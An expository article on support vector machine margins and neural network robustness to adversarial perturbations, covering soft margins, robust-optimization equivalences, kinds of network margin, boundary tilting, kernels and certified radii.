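# Large margins and the robustness of neural networks: what the support vector machine analogy shows and where it fails

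## Margins, soft margins and small perturbations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". The inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another make up its decision boundary, and the margin of an input is its distance from that boundary. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes of training examples with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap on either side. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the version in general use, which handles the case where no flat surface separates the examples without error. It has a parameter that sets how much error to accept in return for a wider gap.

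Cortes and Vapnik used large margins to get good predictions on examples outside the training set. Researchers later applied the idea to the robustness of neural networks, which can change their answers when someone alters an image by an amount too small to see. A natural guess is that the networks' decision boundaries run too close to the data, so moving them away should help. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because "the margin" of a network can mean at least four different things, whereas for a flat boundary it is one quantity up to a scale factor.

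### Distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and multiplies each number by its weight in a second list, w. It then sums the products and adds an offset b to get the score, w·x + b. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. The boundary between the classes is the set of points where the score is zero, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

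The distance from x to the boundary depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a move. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

For any of these the distance has a short formula. A move δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, wherever it starts. Let ‖w‖\* stand for the largest score change that a move of size one can cause; mathematicians call this number the dual norm of w. A move of size r then changes the score by at most r‖w‖\*. To reach the boundary the move has to cancel the whole score, so its size must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*. A move of just that size, in the most effective direction, does reach it. Hence

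distance from x to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, uses a closed form of this kind to build a method for separating two sets of points. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) prove the formula in an appendix to *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* because their training method for networks depends on it.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the most effective perturbation of size one shifts every coordinate by one in whichever direction helps. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the largest absolute weight, because the most effective perturbation changes only the coordinate with that weight.

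For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The Euclidean norm of w is 5, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). In the maximum norm, the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. Lowering both coordinates by that amount brings the score to zero. In the ℓ1 norm, the divisor is 4 and the distance is 5.

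These figures are close together in two dimensions, but they can be far apart in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, the sum of the absolute weights can be as much as √d times the Euclidean norm. For the small colour photographs researchers often use, which consist of 3,072 numbers, this factor can be as large as 55, so a distance means little unless the norm is named.

Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score of x from 20 to 200 but leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged. The Euclidean norm of w rises from 5 to 50 and the sum of its absolute weights from 7 to 70, so the distances are still 4 and 20/7. A score alone therefore can't tell us the distance to the boundary. It has to be divided by a norm of w, which grows by the same factor.

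### The hard margin

Suppose the training set consists of points xᵢ with labels yᵢ = +1 or −1, and that some hyperplane puts every point on its correct side. The hard-margin problem is to find the separating hyperplane whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. Distance can be measured in any norm, but the most popular version uses Euclidean distance (Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía, 2020), and from here on ‖w‖ means the Euclidean norm.

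The scaling just described is a nuisance here, because (w, b) and (10w, 10b) are the same hyperplane and the problem has infinitely many equivalent solutions. The usual cure is to fix the scale by requiring that the nearest point have a score of exactly 1 or −1. Its distance is then 1/‖w‖, and making that distance large is the same as making ‖w‖ small:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

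If x = (3, 4) were the nearest training point in the example above, one would divide w and b by 20. The new w is (0.15, 0.2), its norm is 0.25, and 1/0.25 is again the distance of 4. Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, course notes from the University of Waterloo, points out that any positive number would work in place of 1, but zero would not, since w = 0 and b = 0 would then satisfy every constraint.

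The solution has a simple geometry. The boundary lies midway between two parallel hyperplanes, where the score is +1 and −1, and no training point lies between them. Each of these two edges touches at least one training point. If one of them touched none, one could shift b a little to leave slack on both sides and then shrink w, which would improve on the supposed best solution. Points that lie on the edges are the support vectors. They alone fix the answer, and deleting any other training point leaves the hyperplane where it is. (Cortes and Vapnik use "margin" for the full gap between the edges, 2/‖w‖. Others use it for half of that, the distance from boundary to edge.)

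### The soft margin and the parameter C

Real data seldom separate so neatly, and even when they do, one odd example close to the other class can force the gap to be very narrow. Cortes and Vapnik considered the obvious remedy, which is to make as few training errors as possible and then maximise the margin for the rest. But minimising the number of errors is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. They minimised the total size of the violations instead, which leads to a convex problem that standard methods solve. In the form now common in textbooks, the soft-margin problem is

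minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the sum runs over the training points. The term max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on or beyond its own edge and grows linearly with the shortfall otherwise. The size of the shortfall is the point's slack. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the point is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the gap, and a slack above 1 means that the classifier gets it wrong. Slack is in units of score, so one has to divide it by ‖w‖ to turn it into a distance.

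The parameter C sets how heavily the objective penalizes slack. When C is very large, almost any violation adds more to the objective than narrowing the gap would, and on separable data the solution is the hard-margin one. A small C favors a wide gap even if it means many violations. C also limits how much any one training point can contribute to the boundary. At the solution, w is a weighted sum of training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C. Points strictly beyond their edge have αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. Points with positive slack have αᵢ = C, and points on an edge can have any αᵢ in the range. The points with nonzero αᵢ are the support vectors of the soft-margin problem.

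Yu (2025), in *Soft-margin Support Vector Machines*, gives a minimal example with two points on a line, one at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1. The optimal weight w is the smaller of 1 and 2C. When C is at least 0.5, w = 1, the margin's edges pass through the two points, and there is no slack. When C is 0.1, w falls to 0.2 and the edges move to −5 and +5, far outside the data. With b = 0, each point then has a slack of 0.8, and the objective value is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for the hard-margin solution.

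In this example, the half-gap 1/‖w‖ has grown from 1 to 5, but with b = 0 the boundary is still at zero and each point is still at distance 1 from it. Once slack is allowed, the half-gap need not equal the distance from the data to the boundary. Also, b is no longer unique. Any value from −0.8 to 0.8 gives the same objective value, so the boundary can be anywhere from −4 to 4, and most of those positions misclassify one of the two points even though they are easy to separate. A small C gives a wide gap in the sense of a small ‖w‖ but guarantees nothing more by itself, although under certain conditions a penalty on the norm of w is equivalent to training against worst-case shifts of the data.

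### Networks and adversarial perturbations

Support vector machines can also produce curved boundaries. Cortes and Vapnik send each input through a nonlinear map, chosen in advance, into a space with many more dimensions, and place the hyperplane there. The margin is then a distance in the new space rather than a distance between inputs. They describe the result as a kind of two-layer network.

In a neural network, training also shapes the map. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums, adds offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) splits a network into two parts, which makes the connection with linear classifiers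 easy to see. The early layers turn the input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer computes one linear score per class, w_k·h(x) + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the decision boundary consists of the points where the two highest scores tie. This boundary is made of flat pieces in the space of features, but in the space of inputs it can bend in any way the earlier layers permit.

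An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to cause a wrong prediction. Defining "small" requires a norm and a limit, called the perturbation budget ε. For small photographs, a common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so this budget allows each value to move by up to eight of the original steps. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full amount has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, compared with about 0.03 in the maximum norm.

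Finding such perturbations is an optimisation problem. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each input value affects the scores. Some attacks limit the size of the change and look for the most damaging one within that limit; projected gradient descent is the best known. Others, such as DeepFool and the fast adaptive boundary attack, look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. A successful attack of either kind proves that the boundary is no farther away than the perturbation it found, but a failed attack does not prove that the boundary is farther away, because the search may have been poor.

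Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget ε. With a perfect attack, it would equal the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated distances with the fast adaptive boundary attack and calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and farther than 8/255 from the boundary. They compared this share with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Averaged over their models, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and by 0.48 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Agreement between two attacks is a useful check, though both could miss the same perturbations.

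### Four margins

In the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) complains that the literature uses "margin" for output, input and hidden margins without distinguishing them. Theoretical work on training uses the word in a fourth sense.

The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. Computing it takes one pass through the network. Ngnawé and colleagues call it the logit margin and compute it for the predicted class, which gives the same number when the prediction is right.

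The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input, in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class, so if the input margin of x is larger than the perturbation budget ε, no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Nobody can compute this margin exactly for a large network. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) explains that the distance from a point to a hyperplane has a closed form, but the distance to a general nonlinear surface is intractable. Researchers estimate the margin with attacks, or by treating the network as linear near the point.

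The hidden-layer margin is the size of the smallest change, made directly to a layer's activations, that changes the predicted class. At the last hidden layer the boundary is flat, so the formula for linear classifiers applies again. If i is the predicted class, the margin is the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of the score difference divided by the dual norm of w_i − w_j. Ngnawé and colleagues note that this margin is proportional to the output margin when every pair of class weight vectors is equally far apart, and generally only then.

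The parameter-space margin is the smallest output margin on the training set, adjusted for the size of the weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) defines it for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The margin is the smallest output margin divided by the L-th power of the Euclidean norm of all the weights. It has one value for a network and its training set, whereas the other three margins have a value for each input.

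For a linear classifier with two classes, these distinctions hardly matter, because enlarging one margin at a fixed size of w enlarges the others. The output margin of a correctly classified point is |w·x + b|. The input margin is that number divided by the dual norm of w, which is the same for every point. There is no hidden layer, and with no offset L is 1. The parameter-space margin is then the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which is what a hard-margin support vector machine maximises.

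This fails even for a network with a single hidden layer. Let the input be one number x, let two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the score be 10h₁ − h₂, with a positive score meaning class +1. The score is 10x for positive x and x for negative x, so the boundary is at zero and the slope is ten times steeper for positive x. Suppose the training set is x = 1 with label +1 and x = −5 with label −1. The last column of the table shows the effect of multiplying the weights into the hidden units by 10 and dividing the weights out of them by 10, which leaves the score of every input unchanged.

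| Margin | x = 1 | x = −5 | After rescaling the two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 5 | unchanged |
| Input | 1 | 5 | unchanged |
| Hidden-layer (Euclidean) | 1.0 | 0.5 | ten times larger |
| Parameter-space (one figure for the set) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.025 |

The point with twice the output margin has one fifth of the input margin. The input margin is the output margin divided by the slope of the score, and in a network that slope varies from place to place. An upper limit on the slope would turn an output margin into a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. The hidden-layer margin ranks the two points in the same order as the output margin, which is the reverse of their order by input margin. Part of the reason is that no input could produce the nearest boundary point in the hidden layer. Both units are active there, which would require x to be positive and negative at once.

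The last column shows the network's version of the scaling example. Jiang and colleagues point out that increasing one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's can increase the hidden-layer distances by any factor without changing how the network classifies any input. They therefore divide hidden-layer margins by a measure of how widely the activations at that layer spread, which cancels the factor of ten in the table. Doubling every weight in the small network multiplies the scores by four but leaves the parameter-space margin at 0.049. Increasing one layer's weights and shrinking the other's roughly halves that margin, although neither change moves the boundary.

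## The view that a soft margin is protection against perturbation

Cortes and Vapnik introduced slack to handle data that no hyperplane separates. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that, on such data, the same method is also the best defence against an opponent who moves the training points. On this view, anyone who trains a support vector machine has already trained for robustness, and the parameter C determines how robust the machine is.

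### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an opponent may move each training point xᵢ by some δᵢ, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. The trainer picks w and b, and the opponent then picks the moves that make the total hinge loss as large as possible. Nothing in this game penalises the size of w. Xu and colleagues proved that when no hyperplane separates the two classes, the trainer's best choice is the one that minimises

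c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

which is the ordinary hinge loss plus c times the norm of w.

The proof fixes w and b and shows that the most the opponent can add to the loss is exactly c‖w‖. One half of the proof shows that the opponent cannot add more. Moving xᵢ by δᵢ lowers yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖, and the hinge loss never rises by more than that quantity falls. The lengths of the moves sum to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖.

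The other half shows that the opponent can add that much. Since the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves at least one point not on its correct side. The hinge loss of that point is already at least 1, so it lies on the sloping part of the function, where each unit decrease in score adds one unit of loss. The opponent uses the whole budget to push this one point straight towards the wrong side, which raises the loss by c‖w‖. The two objectives are therefore equal at every w and b, so they have the same minimisers.

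The second half of the proof implies that the opponent never gains by disturbing more than one point. The theorem therefore holds unchanged for a much weaker opponent, who may move only one training point, by up to c. Xu and colleagues state it for a family of budgets between this one and the original.

The result also holds if c limits the disturbances in another norm, and the penalty is then c times the dual norm of w. The usual Euclidean penalty thus corresponds to disturbances that can be equally long in every direction. To guard against disturbances measured in the maximum norm, one would penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead. Xu and colleagues think the penalty should follow from what is known about the disturbance. For example, they derive a different penalty for photographs taken under varying light, where each pixel may change a lot but all the pixels change by nearly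 the same amount.

### How c relates to C

The usual soft-margin problem has ½‖w‖² where the theorem has c‖w‖, and it multiplies the hinge loss by C. The two problems still share their solutions, and the first-order conditions show how the parameters correspond. Let ŵ be a solution other than zero, and let g be the slope of the total hinge loss with respect to w at that solution. (Where the loss has a kink, g is one of the slopes between those on either side.) The usual problem requires

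ŵ + Cg = 0, so g = −ŵ/C.

The problem in the theorem requires

cŵ/‖ŵ‖ + g = 0, so g = −cŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The condition on b is the same in both. Both problems are convex, so any point that satisfies the conditions is a solution, and the same ŵ satisfies both sets when c/‖ŵ‖ = 1/C. Hence

C = ‖ŵ‖/c, or c = ‖ŵ‖/C.

A large C therefore corresponds to a small disturbance. Raising C can also raise ‖ŵ‖, but never enough to increase c. Each solution minimizes the hinge loss for its value of ‖w‖, and c is the rate at which that minimum loss falls as ‖w‖ increases. Because the loss is convex, this rate cannot increase as ‖w‖ grows.

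Yu's two points at −1 and +1, for which ŵ is the smaller of 1 and 2C, show that the correspondence is not one to one. At C = 5 the weight is 1 and c is 0.2. At C = 0.5 the weight is also 1 and c is 2. For every smaller C the weight is 2C, so c stays at 2. If c is larger than 2, the problem in the theorem has the solution w = 0, which gives no boundary at all, and no value of C corresponds to it. (These two points are separable. That doesn't matter for the relation between C and c, though it does for the theorem.)

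People usually choose C by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. This choice also sets how much disturbance the classifier is protected against, though they probably don't know the amount. When something is known about the disturbance, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating its expected total and using that as c.

### A shared budget and a budget for every input

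The opponent in the theorem has one perturbation budget to share across the whole training set, whereas an attacker on a deployed classifier can usually perturb every input by up to ε.

By the distance formula, such a perturbation can lower y(w·x + b) by as much as ε‖w‖\*, so the worst-case hinge loss of a single point is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖\*).

Here the extra term is inside the maximum, whereas the theorem puts it outside, where it counts once for the whole sample. If all m training points lie on or inside their edges, moving the term outside doesn't change the total, which is the ordinary hinge loss plus mε‖w‖\*. Otherwise that sum is only an upper bound, because it includes ε‖w‖\* for every point, even though a point with a score more than ε‖w‖\* beyond its edge adds nothing to the attacker's total.

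For 6,000 training images, the penalty that covers a perturbation of ε to every image has c = 6,000ε, so a classifier trained with a given c has a guarantee against a perturbation of only c/6,000 per image. In their preprint, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) mention the same factor of m as a reason to avoid budgets for each point, because the resulting penalty would be "overly conservative". That objection is fair for noise, since random errors seldom all point in the worst direction at once, but an attacker can make them do so.

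Xu and colleagues use a separate budget for each point only in their proof that support vector machines generalise. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pair each test point, where possible, with a training point of the same class at most c away. The average test error is then at most the sum of the share of unpaired test points, c‖w‖ and the average training hinge loss. Because the loss is averaged, a coefficient of c on ‖w‖ is enough to cover a move of c by every point.

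As the sample grows, the share of points without a partner goes to zero, which proves consistency. The proof divides the input space into cells small enough that two points in the same cell are within c of each other, and its bound is uninformative until there are more training points than cells. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and c = 1, the cells have sides of 1/28 and each class has 28⁷⁸⁴ of them. The result explains why robustness and generalisation are connected in principle, but it gives no usable bound for images.

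### When the data are separable

The second half of the proof requires a point that has some hinge loss or lies on its edge. On separable data, the trainer can choose w and b so that every point is well beyond its edge. The opponent must then use part of the budget before the loss starts to rise, so it adds less than c‖w‖. The penalised objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the two may have different minimisers.

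Yu's two points show the difference. Take c = 0.5. The penalised problem has the solution w = 1 and b = 0, where the objective is 0.5, compared with 1 at w = 2. But at w = 2 the opponent cannot cause any loss, because both points have a score of size 2 and a move of 0.5 reduces a score only to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero. Every larger w also gives a worst-case loss of zero. As w grows, the boundary may lie almost anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, since any point in that interval is more than 0.5 away from both training points. The robust problem requires only enough distance to absorb the budget, while the penalised problem still favours the widest gap. So on separable data a support vector machine solves a different problem from the robust one, though arguably a more useful one.

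### A wider gap that protects nothing

An example in one dimension shows how far the width of the gap can come apart from the protection. There is no offset, and there are two training points of the positive class, at 1 and at 0.2. The objective is

½w² + C[max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 − 0.2w)].

Between w = 1 and w = 5, only the near point has any hinge loss, and the slope of the objective is w − 0.2C. With C = 10, the slope is zero at w = 2. With C = 25, it is zero at w = 5, where the near point reaches the edge of the margin, and raising C above 25 does not change the solution.

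| C | w | Nominal half-width 1/w | Score of the near point | Distance of the near point from the boundary | c = w/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Lowering C from 25 to 10 widens the nominal gap from 0.2 to 0.5 on each side, but only because the soft margin allows the near point to lie inside the gap. The boundary stays at zero, so in every row a change of 0.2 still moves the near point to the boundary.

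The theorem gives the same result. Both C = 10 and C = 25 correspond to a shared budget of 0.2, and an attacker who spends it all on the near point brings that point's score to zero and its loss to 1 under either classifier. If the attacker may instead move each point by 0.1, the same inputs change class under both classifiers, although the total worst-case hinge loss is 0.8 at w = 2 and 0.5 at w = 5, which seems to favour the narrower gap. The theorem is about hinge loss, which can change when w is rescaled even if the boundary doesn't move.

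The example is a little contrived, because in one dimension without an offset the boundary can only be in one place. With more dimensions, C also affects the direction of w, which can make a real difference.

### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject a popular explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues that linear classifiers are fragile in high dimensions because many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. They reply that the score also grows with the number of dimensions, so the ratio of the change to the score need not grow. They trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once with the images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The Euclidean perturbation that caused 99% of the test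 digits to be misclassified was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The perturbation grew by roughly the same factor as the sides of the image, and it looked about equally strong at both sizes.

In their own account, fragility comes from the angle of the boundary. For example, two clusters of points might be centred at −1 and +1 on a horizontal axis, with hardly any vertical spread. A vertical line through the middle separates them and is at distance 1 from both centres. If the line is tilted by 60 degrees, it still separates them, but its distance from the centres falls to 0.5. At 89 degrees the distance is about 0.017, and the accuracy may still be perfect. Because the data hardly vary vertically, the problem never shows up on ordinary test points.

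Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, turn this into a formula. For two classes of equal size with centres i and j, the average signed distance of the training points from the boundary is

½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the two centres, and misclassified points count as negative. The offset b cancels out of the average. The distance is therefore greatest when w points from one centre to the other, as it does in a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer centre.

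The strength of the penalty on ‖w‖ affects θ through the hinge loss. When the penalty is strong, ‖w‖ is small, so all the scores are below 1 and every training point is on the sloping part of the loss. Minimising the loss then maximises the average distance. When the penalty is weak, ‖w‖ is large and almost all of the loss comes from misclassified points. The boundary then turns in whatever direction classifies those last few points correctly, and if the classes differ little along that direction, it ends up close to all the other points.

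*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the first of these regimes holds exactly for a support vector machine without an offset. If, for every training point, the absolute values of its dot products with all the training points, itself included, sum to at most 1/C, then every training point gets the same coefficient, αᵢ = C. The weight vector is then CΣyᵢxᵢ, and if the classes are the same size, it points exactly along the line between their centres. In the one-dimensional example above, the larger sum is 1.2, so the condition holds for C up to about 0.83.

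To test the account, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on every pair of digits, with 3,000 images of each digit and 81 penalty strengths from 0.1 to ten million. The average distance from the images to the boundary was greatest with strong penalties. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the data vary little, and eventually it fitted a few difficult training images but lay very close to the rest. The severity of this effect depended on the pair, since some digits, such as 7s and 9s, are harder to separate than others, such as 0s and 1s.

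This is the best evidence for the view that a soft margin is protection, because here a smaller C moves the boundary away from the data. But while training error was lowest with weak penalties and average distance was greatest with strong ones, test error was lowest with intermediate ones. Very strong penalties ruined the classifier. The average distance doesn't depend on b, so nothing in this regime keeps the boundary between the two classes, and for 1s against 8s the strongest penalty gave very high error. The average distance can also be large even when a few points lie close to the boundary, and an attacker would begin with those points.

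It is less clear whether networks behave the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) works by removing this kind of tilt from a network's boundary.

### Kernels

A support vector machine with a curved boundary maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a larger feature space. Training and prediction need only the dot products k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), so nobody has to compute Φ(x) itself. The function k is called the kernel. Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to this setting by showing that, if the data are not separable in the feature space, penalising the norm of w there is the same as guarding against disturbances there.

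An attacker changes the input, however, so the result needs a link between the two spaces. Xu and colleagues supply it in a lemma. Multiplying out the squared distance between two feature vectors gives

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x).

Suppose the right-hand side is at most f(‖δ‖²) for all sufficiently small δ, where f is continuous and nondecreasing, with f(0) = 0. Then an input change of length ‖δ‖ moves the feature vector by at most √(f(‖δ‖²)). A classifier that tolerates every feature disturbance up to that bound also tolerates the input change.

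For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), the squared distance between the feature vectors of x and x + δ is 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²), which is never more than ‖δ‖²/σ². A change of length r in the input therefore moves the feature vector by at most r/σ, so a point at distance D from the hyperplane in the feature space has an input margin of at least σD.

Two things weaken the result in practice. With the Gaussian kernel, the training points are always separable in the feature space, so the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as explained above. The lemma also holds in only one direction, because most disturbances in the feature space correspond to no input. Guarding against all of them can therefore be a far stricter requirement than guarding against input attacks.

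For kernels that depend only on distance, the equality stated in an appendix to the paper is only an upper bound. For example, if k(x, x) = 1 and w = −Φ(x), the score at x is −1. Input changes just large enough to lower the kernel value to 0.5 can raise the score only to −0.5, whereas the feature disturbance that the appendix treats as equivalent has length 1 and raises it to 0.

The kernel also has to be smooth, as a counterexample from Xu and colleagues shows. Their kernel k(x, x′) is 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, then moves its feature vector by √2, so the margin in the feature space doesn't reflect distances between inputs. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit its training set perfectly, but it gives every new input the same answer, so it is wrong half the time when the two classes are equally common.

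### Very wide networks

The kernel methods above fix Φ before training, whereas a network's features normally change during training. In *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found a case in which the features effectively stay fixed. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to all its weights. As the network's layers get wider, with the usual scaling of the weights, each weight has to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training.

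Chen and colleagues train the network on a soft-margin loss: half the squared norm of the last layer's weights, plus C times the hinge loss. With infinitely small steps, the output f(x) changes at the rate

−f(x) + C Σ yᵢΘ(x, xᵢ),

where Θ is the tangent kernel and the sum runs over the training points that have not yet reached their edges. The first term comes from the penalty. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so shrinking those weights in proportion shrinks the output in proportion. A support vector machine with the fixed kernel Θ follows the same equation under the same kind of training. If the two start from the same outputs, they end with the same classifier.

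The match is approximate at finite width. For a network of width m, the gap between the outputs is at most of order ln m/√m, divided by the strength of the penalty. This bound assumes a loss without kinks, so it does not strictly cover the hinge loss. In an experiment on 128 images of the digits 0 and 1, a network of width 10,000 and the corresponding support vector machine gave nearly the same outputs throughout training.

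The equivalence can be used to prove robustness for an infinitely wide network. The classifier is a weighted sum of kernel values, ΣαᵢΘ(x, xᵢ). One can compute lower and upper bounds on each kernel value over all inputs within δ of a given image in the maximum norm. If the sum is still positive when the lower bounds replace the kernel values with positive αᵢ and the upper bounds replace those with negative αᵢ, no perturbation of size up to δ changes a positive prediction. A search then finds the largest δ that passes this test. This δ is called a certified radius and is a proved lower bound on the image's input margin.

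On 0s against 1s, the average certified radius was about 0.0080. For ordinary two-layer networks Chen and colleagues used a standard method that passes ranges of values through the layers, and the radius fell from 0.0073 at width 1,000 to 0.0003 at width one million. The fall reflects the method, whose limits get looser with every added unit, and is no sign that wider networks are more fragile. The same authors also varied the penalty for a related model, kernel ridge regression, which replaces the hinge loss with squared error:

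| Model | Strength of penalty | Test accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0 | 99.95% | 0.00003 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1 | 99.95% | 0.0010 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 100 | 99.86% | 0.0205 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1,000 | 99.76% | 0.0261 |
| Support vector machine | 0.064 | 99.95% | 0.0081 |

A stronger penalty increased the certified radius by a factor of almost 800 and reduced accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, as the soft-margin view predicts. Some of the increase may come from the certificate, which takes the worst limit for each kernel value separately. This is especially pessimistic when the coefficients αᵢ are large and of mixed sign, as they can be without a penalty. The radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps between black and white, and the task is one of the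 easiest in machine learning.

More fundamentally, this result is limited as a guide to networks in general because the penalty applies only to the last layer and a constant kernel means that the network learns no new features. Learning features is much of what makes ordinary networks useful. Chen and colleagues say that their main results are confined to this linear regime. For networks of practical width, which do change their features, researchers have to add an explicit penalty on distance.

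Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the equivalence for a different purpose, to certify predictions against an attacker who flips training labels but leaves the inputs unchanged. When C is small enough for every αᵢ to equal C, the prediction for a test input is a vote of the training labels, each weighted by its kernel value. An attacker does best to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction first, and counting the flips until the prediction changes gives the exact minimum needed. On CIFAR-10, some predictions provably stayed the same with 1,000 labels flipped, 2% of the training set. The guarantee is exact only at infinite width, and the researchers acknowledge that such a small C may reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network had one hidden layer with no nonlinear function and took its inputs from another, already trained network, so the certified classifier was linear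 in those inputs.

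## The view that networks should be trained for distance from the boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance from a point to the boundary is the point's score divided by the size of the weight vector w, so a penalty on the weights can push the boundary away from the data. In a network, the size of the weights doesn't determine that distance. Several groups therefore hold that networks should be trained for distance directly, and have put the distance, or an estimate of it, into the training loss.

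### From C to λ and γ

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, write the general form of such a loss as

cross-entropy + λ · (penalty on input margins below γ).

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The soft-margin problem has nearly the same form once one divides it by C, which leaves its solution unchanged:

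Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + (1/C) · ½‖w‖².

C multiplies the errors and λ multiplies the penalty, so λ behaves like 1/C. A large λ, like a small C, trades some fit to the training labels for distance from the boundary. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) notes the same inversion between C and weight decay, the usual penalty on a network's squared weights. Elsayed and colleagues instead multiply the cross-entropy by the adjustable factor, which puts it where C would be. They set it to 1 for small images and 0.1 for large photographs, equivalent to λ values of 1 and 10.

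A support vector machine needs no separate target distance, because its hinge loss penalizes scores below 1, and dividing a score by ‖w‖ gives the distance from the boundary. In a network, a target score doesn't correspond to any particular distance, so whoever trains the network has to choose a target distance γ, in the units of the input.

The analogy is loose in other ways too. The term ½‖w‖² is positive for any classifier that has a boundary, whereas the margin penalty vanishes once every training point is farther than γ from the boundary, and λ then has no effect. The soft-margin problem is also convex, so any solution that satisfies the first-order conditions is a global one, and w is unique. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so training ends at some low point that depends on where it started and may not be the best trade-off for the chosen λ and γ. The distance is also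 no longer exact, and networks have no counterpart to the formula c = ‖ŵ‖/C, which gives the amount of disturbance that a given C covers in a support vector machine.

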